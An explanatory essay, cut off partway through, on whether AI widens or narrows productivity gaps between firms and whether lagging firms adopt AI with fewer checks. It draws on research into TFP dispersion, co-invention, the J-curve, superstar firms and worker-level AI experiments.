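# Whether AI widens productivity gaps between firms, and whether lagging firms then become less careful

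## Productivity gaps between firms and the meaning of caution

Productivity is the amount of output a producer gets from its inputs. It varies widely among firms in the same industry, and economists call this spread productivity dispersion. Artificial intelligence could widen the spread if it gives the largest gains to frontier firms, the most productive in their industry, or narrow it if it helps laggards, the firms well behind the frontier, catch up. A separate question is whether a firm whose rivals pull ahead then adopts AI faster and with fewer checks on what the systems do. Economists have studied productivity gaps for decades, mostly with census records of factories, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

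### How economists measure the gap

Labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, is easy to compute but can mislead, because a worker with more machinery produces more. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each and run the same process, but one has eight times the capital of the other. If output rises with the cube root of capital, a common rough assumption, the firm with more capital makes twice as much per worker because it has spent more on equipment, even though it is no better at its business.

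Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by comparing output with all the inputs combined. In the usual notation, Y = A × F(K, L, M), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, M is bought-in materials, and A is TFP. The two firms above have the same A. In *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field, Syverson (2010) calls TFP a residual, the part of output that the measured inputs do not explain, and in some ways a measure of our ignorance. TFP therefore includes the effects of a good plant manager, skills that a headcount misses, and luck.

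The 90/10 ratio is the usual summary of the productivity spread within an industry. It is the productivity of the producer at the 90th percentile divided by that of the producer at the 10th. For US manufacturing, Syverson found an average difference of 0.651 in the natural logarithm of total factor productivity (TFP), which is a ratio of 1.92. The plant at the 90th percentile therefore makes almost twice as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. The industries are narrowly defined, and *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) gives saw-blade manufacturing as an example. An industry one standard deviation above the average has a ratio of about 2.3. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above five.

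Strictly, these are plants, and a firm may own many. De Loecker and Syverson (2021), in *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity*, put the typical ratio in US and Canadian manufacturing at roughly two to one and report that the same broad patterns hold for plants and firms.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024), an official dataset produced jointly with the US Census Bureau, uses a narrower span, comparing plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles in 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as the plant at the 25th. The ratio for total factor productivity (TFP) was about 1.7, which suggests how much of a labour productivity gap can come from equipment and materials. Both spreads were wider in 2021 than in 1987. The TFP gap also varies widely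 by industry. The ratio passed three for beverage makers in some years but never rose much above 1.5 for makers of vehicle bodies and trailers.

### When high prices look like high productivity

All of these figures measure output imperfectly. Census forms record what a plant earned, but seldom how many saw blades it made. Economists adjust revenue for industry-wide price changes, but rarely have the data to adjust for price differences between firms. The resulting measure is price multiplied by physical productivity. In logarithms, ln TFPR = ln P + ln TFPQ, where TFPR is the revenue-based measure, P is the firm's price and TFPQ is productivity in physical units.

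Suppose two bakeries each use the same amount of flour, oven capacity and labor to bake 1,000 loaves a day. One has the only shop in town and charges four dollars a loaf, while the other has competitors and charges three. Measured by revenue, the first bakery is a third more productive, even though both bake the same number of loaves.

Revenue data can also understate how productive efficient firms are, because these firms often pass on some of their lower costs as lower prices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Firms with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while firms with higher revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Revenue data therefore tend to understate differences in physical efficiency between producers, even though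 any single firm's high revenue productivity may owe more to market power than to skill.

A retailer that uses AI to set better prices may earn more without selling more items, and revenue data will show this as a productivity gain. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of large listed US companies, uses revenue per employee, which has both this weakness and that of labour productivity. The paper reasonably explains that measuring TFP requires far richer data.

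Timing also distorts measured productivity. When staff spend a year cleaning data and reorganising work around a new system, their hours count as an input at once, but what they build does not count as output. De Loecker and Syverson describe the result as a J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls, then rises as the investment increases output.

### Why the gaps last

Competition only partly closes such gaps. Syverson found that more productive producers are more likely to survive, a robust result across countries and industries. Yet weak producers remain in business. Regressions of a producer's TFP on its own TFP a year earlier give coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.7, a plant with TFP 20% above its industry's average would on average be about 14% above it the next year.

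De Loecker and Syverson explain this with a model in which two things protect high-cost producers. Customers do not treat rival products as interchangeable, because of taste, transport costs or the effort of searching, so a costlier firm keeps some of its buyers. Starting a business also requires money that the founder cannot recover, which deters newcomers who might displace the firm. The highest unit cost at which a firm can survive is the cube root of 12 × γ × c × f, where γ measures how poorly the products substitute for one another, c is the highest unit cost a newcomer might turn out to have, and f is the cost of entry. An eightfold rise in the cost of entry therefore doubles that limit.

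That explains why weak firms survive, but not why they are weak. Management is part of the reason. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers score over 700 medium-sized firms in four countries on 18 management practices. Syverson reports that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the scores was associated with 3.2 to 7.5% higher TFP. The gap between the same percentiles of TFP was 32%, so management is associated with roughly a tenth to a quarter of it. Size, age and location account for little of the gap, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Much of it remains unexplained, which makes it hard to predict from theory alone how a new technology will change it.

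### What AI could do to the gap

In this example, two firms use equal inputs. The laggard makes 100 units and the leader makes 192, which matches Syverson's ratio. AI then raises the output of both by various amounts.

| Case | Laggard | Leader | Ratio | Gap in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 192 | 1.92 | 92 |
| Both gain 10% | 110 | 211 | 1.92 | 101 |
| Leader gains 15%, laggard 5% | 105 | 221 | 2.10 | 116 |
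| Leader gains 5%, laggard 15% | 115 | 202 | 1.75 | 87 |
| Leader gains 10%, laggard 15% | 115 | 211 | 1.84 | 96 |

When both firms gain 10%, the ratio stays the same, but the gap in units grows from 92 to 101 because the leader started with higher output. In the last row, the laggard improves faster than the leader and the ratio falls, yet the gap in units still grows. To hold that gap at 92, the laggard's percentage gain would have to be 1.92 times the leader's. AI can therefore narrow the gap between two firms by one measure and widen it by the other. Economists who study dispersion generally mean the ratio or its logarithm, though a laggard's owner may care more about the gap in units.

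Arguments about AI and competition also tend to run four claims together:

- AI raises productivity.
- AI raises productivity more at the frontier than among laggards.
- The gap changes how fast laggards adopt AI.
- The gap changes how careful laggards are with it.

AI can raise productivity without widening the gap between firms, and a wider gap doesn't necessarily make lagging firms less careful. If every firm gains 10%, the ratio between leaders' and laggards' productivity stays the same. If leaders gain more, a laggard may rush to catch up, or it may decide that it can't and spend nothing. A laggard that rushes may still test its systems thoroughly. A manager may also rush because the trade press has exaggerated the gap.

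Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, shows how easily the claims can be confused. The index is a consultant's framework for scoring how far a company's use of AI falls short of what its industry allows. Under a heading about urgency, Barr cites the 1.92 ratio and the higher closure rates of low-productivity firms, and treats them as the baseline for the risk of displacement by competitors. But the ratio describes factories from before the current wave of AI, so it does not show whether AI would make a weak plant more productive or how its managers would behave. It also measures a gap in productivity, while Barr's index measures a gap in AI use, and a firm can trail in one and lead in the other. Barr's own calculations are a reason for patience, because the friction and delay in putting AI to work mean that the companies furthest behind in using it do not stand to gain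 the most value.

### Defining caution by what firms do

Any firm can call itself careful, so a useful definition of caution has to rest on acts that leave a record. Most of these acts fall into four kinds. The firm tests a system on its own cases, where it knows the right answers, before relying on it. A person with the authority to overrule the system reviews its output before it reaches a customer or the firm's financial records. Security controls limit which data and accounts the system can reach, and log what it does there. Finally, the firm introduces the system in stages, starting with a few users or low-stakes work, and expands its use only after seeing the results. An AI builder, which develops its own systems, can test the model itself, while an AI buyer has to find out what a vendor's product does with the buyer's own data and customers.

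Speed of adoption is the time from deciding to use a system to using it widely. A firm can adopt a system quickly and still test it carefully. Suppose two insurers buy the same claims assistant. One keeps a file of ten thousand settled claims, runs the assistant on all of them over a weekend, releases it to one office, and extends it to the others two weeks later. The other argues about the budget for a year and then switches the assistant on everywhere without testing it. With the same staff and tools, less time does mean fewer tests, so it is reasonable to worry that lagging firms in a hurry will be less careful. But a researcher who records only the date of adoption can't tell how careful a firm was.

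A firm's level of caution can also vary from one use of AI to another. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that a firm may have many AI applications at once, and that questions such as whether a system is new or who built it have clear answers only for each application. The paper is about classifying uses of AI, not safety, but the same reasoning applies to caution. A bank might reasonably leave AI summaries of its meetings unchecked while having two people review every loan refusal that AI has drafted. Estimates of how many firms use AI also depend on the question asked. One survey that Castellacci cites put the share of US firms using AI at 7% for producing goods or services and 17% for any business function.

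### Selection

Even with good measures of both productivity and care, comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not can give the wrong answer, because better firms may adopt first. Economists call this problem selection. If only the leader in the example buys AI, and the AI has no effect, users will still be 92% ahead of non-users.

Firms that use AI or robots were already well ahead of other firms before these technologies spread. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) traces employment back to 1978 at the establishments of US firms that reported using AI, robots and other technologies in 2016–2018. Among establishments that opened between 1977 and 1984, those owned by future robot users started out 24.3% larger than the rest, and by the 1990s they had also grown by 11.1% more. AI users were also larger and growing faster decades before AI was widely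 available. When robots spread, the robot users' lead in growth shrank from 0.8% a year to 0.4%. Employment is not productivity, and the survey did not record when each firm adopted, so these results are evidence about which firms adopt, but only weak evidence about the effects of adoption.

In *Waiting for Takeoff*, Vu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured productivity directly by linking a Canadian survey to firms' tax filings. Firms that adopted AI in 2020 and 2021 were already more productive than their peers, and adoption made no significant difference to the level or growth of their TFP over the next year or two. This was before generative AI, which writes text and code, reached most offices. The researchers compared the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters, which removes the effect of any fixed head start but not of one that was already growing. Acemoglu and colleagues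 found a growing head start in employment.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* raises the possibility that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive employees find AI more attractive. If so, a simple comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't would make AI look worse than it is.

More productive firms tend to be larger, and large firms are more likely to employ security staff and lawyers, whatever their rivals do. If a survey found that leading firms test their AI systems more than lagging firms do, size alone might explain the difference. To show that falling behind makes a firm less careful, a researcher would have to observe the same firm before and after its position changed, or find firms that learned by chance that they were behind.

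## The view that AI widens the gap

Early adopters of AI were already ahead of other firms, which makes the effect of AI itself harder to isolate. People who expect AI to widen the gap think the qualities that put a firm ahead also help it get more from the technology. Much of the research they draw on concerns computers, software and large companies in the decades before generative AI.

### Co-invention

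A firm seldom gains much by installing a new technology and changing nothing else. Someone has to find a good use for it, rewrite procedures, retrain staff and put the records in order. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, called this work by users co-invention, to distinguish it from the original invention. They studied large US organisations moving from mainframes, the central computers that ran payrolls and bank accounts, to client/server systems, in which desktop computers share work with more powerful machines over a network. Technologists in the late 1980s expected a fairly quick switch because staff found mainframe systems hard to use and change.

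The switch took much longer. Bresnahan and Greenstein had survey data on 12,545 establishments with mainframes in 1989, close to 60% of such users in the country, and followed them until 1994. They found that organisations moved slowly because they had to reinvent their ways of working to use the new machines. This cost more where their uses of computers were complex or unusual, and software bought on the market could not easily lower the cost. The evidence did not support two popular explanations for the delay, that old software and contracts tied customers to IBM and other suppliers, and that computing departments obstructed a change that threatened them.

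Reorganising work around new technology can cost a firm much more than the technology itself. The economist Daniel Rock gives the example of enterprise resource planning software, which handles a company's accounts, stock and orders in one system. A firm can spend $10 million on the hardware and software and another $100 million on reorganising its work.

A firm with clean records, experienced engineers and managers who have reorganised before has already made some of the investments that AI requires. Suppose an AI project would bring any firm $80 million in benefits, and costs $10 million for the system plus $100 million for the supporting data, staff and reorganisation. A leading firm that has already made $60 million of the supporting investments would spend another $50 million and gain $30 million. A lagging firm that starts from nothing would lose $30 million, so its managers are right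 to decline, even though on this view the gap then widens.

Firms differ greatly in the digital assets they have built up. *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, by Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, uses LinkedIn data on firms' IT staff from 1990 to 2016 to estimate digital capital, the assets firms accumulate by investing in computing. By the end of the period, digital capital made up at least a quarter of firms' assets. It was much more concentrated than other assets, with a small group of firms holding a disproportionate share. A firm's digital capital also predicted its productivity about three years later. That fits the argument, though well-run firms may build more digital capital and also be more productive for other reasons.

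The mainframe study supports the widening view less than it first appears to. In its theory, the organisations with the most complicated systems find switching hardest and finish last. Many highly productive firms are large and have decades of custom software to work around, so a smaller competitor with simple systems might adapt sooner.

### Copying a better process

Once a firm has designed a better process, it can often use it many times at little extra cost. A bank that improves its checks on loan applications can install the new checks in every branch. Its competitors may see its lower prices without learning how it achieved them.

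Rock's figures show why size matters. If the whole $110 million is a one-off cost that doesn't depend on the size of the firm, and the new system cuts annual costs by 1%, a firm with annual costs of $11 billion recovers the money in a year. A firm with annual costs of $1.1 billion needs ten years, by which time the system may be obsolete. In practice a bigger firm also has more people to retrain, so only part of the cost is fixed, and the bigger firm's advantage comes from that part.

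This mechanism favours large firms, so it widens the productivity gap only to the extent that larger firms are more productive, as they tend to be.

### Data and experience

Firms can also learn from using AI. A lender can record which borrowers repaid and which of the system's recommendations its staff overruled, then improve the next version using data its competitors don't have.

Whether this makes a lead grow depends on how quickly the value of extra data declines. Suppose a system's error rate drops by a tenth every time the number of past cases doubles. A firm with 8,000 cases would then have an error rate 27% lower than a firm with 1,000. If each firm handles another 8,000 cases the following year, the difference shrinks to about 8%. If both firms' cases grow at the same percentage rate, the leader keeps its 27% advantage. The advantage grows only if the leader's cases multiply faster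 than the rival's, perhaps because its greater accuracy wins customers.

AI builders probably benefit more from this loop than AI buyers. In *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, an OECD paper, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2024) note that the feedback between an AI system's outputs and inputs occurs mostly in training, before anyone uses the system. A firm that buys a finished system can still learn which questions to ask it and which answers to distrust, but that knowledge is held by its own staff and in its own records.

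Firms also need some data and knowledge from outside. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied Chinese listed firms from 2016 to 2022. They measured each technical field's readiness for AI by how often its patents also carried AI classification codes. Firms with strong AI capabilities gained more in productivity where readiness was high, and gained little in fields that were unprepared or already obsolete. The result held when the researchers used local government AI policies as a source of variation in AI investment that firms had not chosen.

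Zeng and colleagues traced the improvements in readiness mainly to academic research, and less to firms' own changes of direction. They argue that such advances move the frontier for every firm in a field and make it easier for newcomers to enter. This suggests larger differences between industries, while the widening view is about differences between firms in the same industry.

### Sales, staff and capital

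The best-known theory of how leading firms pull away from the rest began as an explanation for why workers' share of national income has fallen in many countries in recent decades. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2023) proposed that globalisation or new technology pushes sales toward the most productive firms in each industry, and tested this using US census records of individual firms since 1982. These "superstar firms" are more profitable and pay out a smaller share of their revenue in wages. As they take over more of the economy, the overall labour share falls, even if the typical firm's share stays the same.

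In this theory, a small change in customers' behaviour is enough to widen the gap. If buyers can compare prices and quality more easily, for example through the internet, a firm with a modest advantage wins many more orders than it used to. Larger sales then strengthen the other mechanisms, because the firm can spread the cost of a new process over more output and collect more data. High profits also let it outbid rivals for skilled staff and attract investors.

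In a 2020 version of the same paper, the researchers predicted that industries becoming more concentrated would have faster productivity growth, and their data supported this. But concentration can raise an industry's productivity without widening the gap between its firms. The leader and laggard in the earlier example make 192 and 100 units from the same inputs. If each has half the industry's inputs, average output is 146. If the leader's share rises to 80%, the average becomes about 174, a gain of 19%, although neither firm has improved and the ratio between them is still 1.92. Rising concentration is therefore weak evidence that productivity dispersion is growing. The superstar theory mainly explains why a gap of a given size might come to matter more.

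### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also produces the J-curve mentioned earlier, which distorts the statistics economists would use to look for a widening gap. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled how the curve arises when firms adopt a general purpose technology. Such technologies, which include electricity and computers, spread through the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. The three economists count AI among them.

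For example, a firm might have 100 workers who each make 100 units a year. For two years, it assigns five of them to redesign the work around an AI system. The other 95 make 9,500 units a year. Statisticians divide that by all 100 workers, so measured output per worker falls 5%, to 95 units.

The five have also been producing something. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson 2019), an earlier research brief by the same economists, argues that a firm will keep investing in such assets until the last dollar spent adds just a dollar of value. If the redesign is worth its cost, the firm makes 9,500 units of goods and 500 units' worth of new process in each of the two years, so its full output hasn't changed.

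In the third year the five workers return to their old jobs, and the new process lets the firm make 300 extra units a year for five years. Measured productivity rises 8%, from 95 to 103 units per worker. The extra units are a return of roughly 13% a year on the 1,000 units the firm gave up. Measured productivity understated the firm's performance while it was investing and overstates it now, because nobody counts the new process as an input.

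For a whole economy, Syverson (2022), in slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, reduces the model to one line:

g* = (1 − η) × g + η × (i − k)

Here g* is the true growth rate of total factor productivity, g is the measured rate, η is unrecorded investment's share of total output, i is the growth rate of that investment, and k is the growth rate of capital. The formula assumes that unrecorded capital grows as fast as ordinary capital and that statisticians credit its earnings to ordinary capital. Suppose measured growth is 1%, η is 5%, capital grows by 3% and unrecorded investment grows by 20%. True growth is then 1.8%, so the measured rate is too low. If growth in unrecorded investment later slows to 1%, true growth is 0.85%, and the measured rate is too high.

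The error depends on how fast hidden investment grows, so a large but steady amount causes little error. Syverson estimates that each dollar of research and development comes with about another dollar of hidden assets, but the error is small because firms have invested at a stable rate for decades. The error is larger for computer hardware and software. After adjusting for the hidden assets that go with them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

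That estimate relies on share prices. It compares a firm's stock market value with the assets on its books and treats the excess associated with computers as hidden investment. The economists assumed about $10 of market value for each dollar spent on computers, based on a 2002 estimate of $12 with a standard error of $4. Part of that value could come from market power or overly optimistic investors. The danger is greater with AI, since Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019), in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, found that AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. They think investors were anticipating future returns, which is plausible, but it remains uncertain whether those returns will arrive.

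The model describes an economy and doesn't distinguish leaders from laggards. Applying it to the two firms in the earlier example shows a problem with measuring the gap. In the table, both firms carry out the redesign described above and get the same percentage gains, but the leader starts two years earlier.

| Years | Leader | Laggard | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 192 | 100 | 1.92 |
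| 1–2: leader redesigns | 182 | 100 | 1.82 |
| 3–4: leader gains, laggard redesigns | 198 | 95 | 2.08 |
| 5–7: both gain | 198 | 103 | 1.92 |

A researcher would find that AI narrows the gap if the data ended in year two but widens it if they ended in year four, and neither change lasts. For the gap to stay wide, the laggard has to skip the redesign or gain less from it, or the leader has to keep starting new redesigns. Proponents expect the gap to stay wide because of co-invention, copying, data and the pull of talent.

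### What the view predicts

If the view is right, firms that had more digital capital before AI became available should gain more from it than otherwise similar firms. To test this, researchers would need figures for digital capital from before adoption, because AI projects add to it. If digital capital takes about three years to affect productivity, a study that follows adopters for only one or two years may capture just an initial fall in productivity. Zeng and colleagues cite US census research by McElheran and colleagues that found a 2% productivity loss after firms adopted AI.

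If AI widens the gap, productivity dispersion should rise faster in industries that use AI heavily than in those that don't. Without that comparison, a rise in the heavy-use industries would be weak evidence, because gaps in US manufacturing were already wider in 2021 than in 1987, and the spread of computers may have contributed.

The view also predicts that lagging firms will do little catching up. If a firm keeps 70% of its productivity advantage each year, as in the earlier example, a 20% lead over its industry's average shrinks to about 3% after five years. If AI let leaders keep 90% a year, the lead would still be about 12%. A change of that size should show up in several years of data on firms' productivity. If less productive firms that adopt AI catch up as fast as such firms did before, that would be evidence against the view, even if leaders gain a great deal.

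### The objection from bought-in AI

Firms that buy AI may avoid most of the spending that the argument depends on. Filippucci and colleagues describe an AI system as a bundle of skills, software, data and computing power, each of which needs the others. A vendor supplies nearly all of that bundle, and staff can use a general assistant by typing ordinary sentences. Castellacci therefore expects firms to need fewer complementary assets when they buy AI than when they build it. Rock's ratio of ten dollars spent on reorganisation for every dollar spent on technology comes from software that a company had to fit its whole business around, so it may be a poor guide to the cost of adopting a chat assistant.

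Proponents can answer that a tool every firm can buy gives none of them an advantage, so the difference between firms will come from what each one adds to it. Castellacci describes a case that supports them. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG took an assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors, and connected it to records of KPMG's past projects, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation on moving clients from one system to another. KPMG trained no new model, but it had to choose which of three million documents to give the assistant. Coding errors then fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day.

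The case shows that a large firm can turn a common tool into something its rivals can't simply buy. But it is a single success story, and without figures for a competitor that used the plain assistant, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the archive. The minutes saved also don't prove that the whole firm became more productive. A lead of this kind may not last either, since Castellacci points out that a novel application becomes an established one once competitors imitate it.

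The dispute is largely about how much of the gain comes from the tool alone. Suppose AI raises every firm's output by 10% as soon as staff start using it. If redesigning the work adds another 10 points, and only the leader manages it, the ratio in the earlier example rises from 1.92 to 2.09. If redesign adds one point, the ratio rises only to 1.94. Bresnahan and Greenstein's evidence suggests that redesign contributes a lot, but it comes from the 1990s, when the available tools couldn't write software. An AI system that can do part of the adapting might lower the cost of co-invention for the firms that have built the least.

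## The view that AI narrows the gap

People who expect AI to narrow the gap think that most of the gain comes from the tool itself, which weak firms can buy as easily as strong ones. On this view, lagging firms should gain more because their staff have more to learn from it and because they can copy the uses that their rivals have already found to work.

### A tool that every firm can buy

Much of the advantage of size disappears when a firm rents AI instead of building it. If a vendor charges $30 a month per user, a firm with 20 staff pays $7,200 a year and a firm with 20,000 pays $7.2 million, which is the same per head. The vendor has paid the large one-off cost of training the model and spreads it over all its customers.

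Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a think-tank review sceptical of new AI regulation, conclude that AI lets many businesses compete at a smaller scale. They cite research on business registrations in which Junhui Jeff Cai and colleagues found that, after the release of ChatGPT, more first-time founders and founders with few resources started firms, and the new firms had smaller founding teams. They also cite an OECD survey in which about 31% of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries had adopted generative AI by 2024.

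Entry by new firms is good for competition, but it doesn't mean that lagging firms are catching up, and a wave of inexperienced entrants could widen the measured productivity gap for a few years. Equal access to AI doesn't narrow the productivity ratio between existing firms either, unless AI raises the lagging firm's productivity by a larger percentage.

### Which workers gain most

The best-known evidence that AI might narrow the gap comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

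Only two people ran the training sessions, so agents on the same team got access at different times, and the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with colleagues still waiting for it. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, from a base of about two. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas 2026), a running review of the research, puts the gain for less experienced agents at 30 to 35%. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little.

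Managers chose who got access first and tended to pick stronger agents, who already solved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got access. The 15% figure accounts for this by comparing each agent with their own earlier record. A small pilot in which the company chose users at random gave similar results.

The assistant probably helped novices by passing on what the best agents did, including habits that are hard to write in a manual, such as knowing when to ask a clarifying question. Its developers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Agents who had used it kept part of their gain during software outages, so they seem to have learned something from it.

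Later experiments with newer models have mostly found the same pattern. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that when the Chinese retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen support agents, weaker agents gained most in speed and customer ratings. Among the top fifth of agents, however, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days, perhaps because the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. The gap between agents therefore narrowed partly because the best agents got worse.

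An experiment in Argentina comes closer to a comparison between firms, because its participants hadn't all been hired by the same employer. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults with different levels of education in late 2025. Each had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem, and some had help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With AI, both groups improved and the gap shrank by three-quarters, to 0.14. When everyone then answered questions without AI, the less educated people who had used it trailed by 0.20. The task needed no knowledge of a particular firm or trade, so the result may not carry over to jobs that require it.

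Some studies point the other way. Cruces and colleagues cite research by Daniotti and colleagues on more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains from AI went mainly to experienced developers. They also describe an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. On tasks GPT-4 could do well, consultants in the weaker half improved by about 43% and those in the stronger half by 17%. On a task it could not do well, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

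*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, proposes a rule that fits most of these results. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, but it widens gaps or does harm when users must judge for themselves what to accept. If that is right, AI should narrow gaps in more kinds of work as it becomes reliable at them, which is probably the best reason to expect lagging firms to gain.

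### From workers to firms

If weaker workers gain most from AI, firms that employ many of them should gain most. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each, and weaker workers make 10 units a day while stronger ones make 20. The laggard has 80 weaker workers and makes 1,200 units, while the leader has 20 and makes 1,800, or 1.5 times as much. If AI raises the output of weaker workers by 30% and does nothing for the rest, the firms make 1,440 and 1,860 units, and the ratio falls to 1.29.

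This assumes that weak workers are alike across firms. But the support-agent study ranked agents only against others at the same company, and its assistant learned from that company's own chats. In the next example, half of the lagging firm's agents solve 8 problems a day and the other half solve 12. In the leading firm, the two halves solve 14 and 24. AI then moves each agent halfway towards the best agent in either their own firm or the industry.

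| Case | Laggard's average | Leader's average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 19 | 1.90 |
| AI passes on the habits of each firm's own best agents | 11 | 21.5 | 1.95 |
| AI passes on the habits of the industry's best agents | 17 | 21.5 | 1.26 |

In the middle row, agents become more equal inside both firms, yet the ratio between the firms rises slightly. Whether greater equality among workers also makes firms more equal depends heavily on whose expertise is built into the tool. A general assistant like the one in Argentina brings in knowledge from outside, which favours the lagging firm. But a leading firm has good reason to keep its best employees' work out of a product that its competitors can buy.

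Making workers faster also doesn't always make a firm more productive. Imas describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought AI coding tools. Engineers finished tasks 8.7% faster, but output rose significantly only at firms whose main product is software. A retailer that finishes its website sooner doesn't necessarily sell more. Eighteen months after the purchase, only about half of the engineers had started using the tools.

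### When the owner has to judge the advice

Very small businesses are a useful test because the person who uses the AI also runs the firm. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could message a business mentor built on GPT-4 about anything over WhatsApp.

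The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. In the working paper, owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did about 8% worse because of the mentor, while those doing well gained just over 15%. The final article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weak performers and describes the gain of over 15% for strong performers only as possible. The firmest result is the difference between the two groups, which was more than 0.20 standard deviations.

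Accounts of the cause conflict. Imas says weaker owners asked about harder and more open-ended problems. The final article reports that the difference does not appear to come from the questions or the advice, and attributes it to which advice the owners chose to act on. The article's explanation deserves more weight because it comes from the people who ran the experiment.

The Kenyan mentor is now an old system, and a better model would presumably give better advice. But newer experiments suggest that users' judgement still matters. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject, some with AI. Skill at questioning the AI, filtering its answers and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of that skill gained little or even did worse.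 Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject reduced the spread in results. So a lagging firm may be able to fix the relevant weakness with training and standard procedures, at much less cost than rebuilding its whole workforce.

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), co-written by Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan study, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, all of them got access to leading models, credits to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of other firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

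That is strong evidence that firms can learn from one another's use of AI, and that firms with access alone miss much of the gain. The extra revenue was largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the best results were far higher in the group that saw the cases than in the other group. We can't tell from this whether the firms that started ahead gained most, because a startup near the bottom may have jumped to the top. But it does mean that cheap, useful information can spread firms further apart.

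### Copying what leaders have proved

Copying is the oldest argument for expecting laggards to catch up, and it predates AI. A leader pays for the experiments that fail as well as those that work, while a follower only has to imitate the successes. Economists usually write the idea as an equation for a firm's growth in productivity over a year:

growth of laggard = λ × growth of frontier + β × ln(A_F / A_L) + other influences

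A_F is the frontier's productivity in the previous year and A_L is the laggard's. The coefficient λ is the share of the frontier's growth that reaches the laggard immediately, and β is the catch-up rate. The further behind a firm is, the more it can copy, so the faster it should grow.

With a catch-up rate of 0.1, a gap of 0.5 adds 5 percentage points to the laggard's growth that year. The gap is a logarithm, so 0.5 means the frontier is about 65% more productive. A laggard that is half as productive as the frontier has a gap of 0.69 and gets a boost of 6.9 points. The boost shrinks as the firm catches up. If the frontier stood still, the gap would halve in a little under seven years.

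The frontier usually keeps moving, and the gap settles where laggards' catch-up growth equals the frontier's growth. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, none of that growth reaches laggards immediately, and the catch-up rate is 0.1, the gap settles at 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, which is a lead of 22%. If AI raises the catch-up rate to 0.15, the lead falls to 14%. But if AI also raises the frontier's growth to 3%, the lead returns to 22%. For the gap to narrow in this model, AI has to raise the catch-up rate by a larger proportion than it raises the frontier's growth.

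*Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 13 countries between 1995 and 2014 to estimate the catch-up rate for the least productive 40% of firms in each industry. The estimated rate is about 0.19 for labour productivity and 0.13 for total factor productivity (TFP). At the lower rate, a firm facing the familiar productivity ratio of 1.92 would gain almost nine percentage points of growth in a year.

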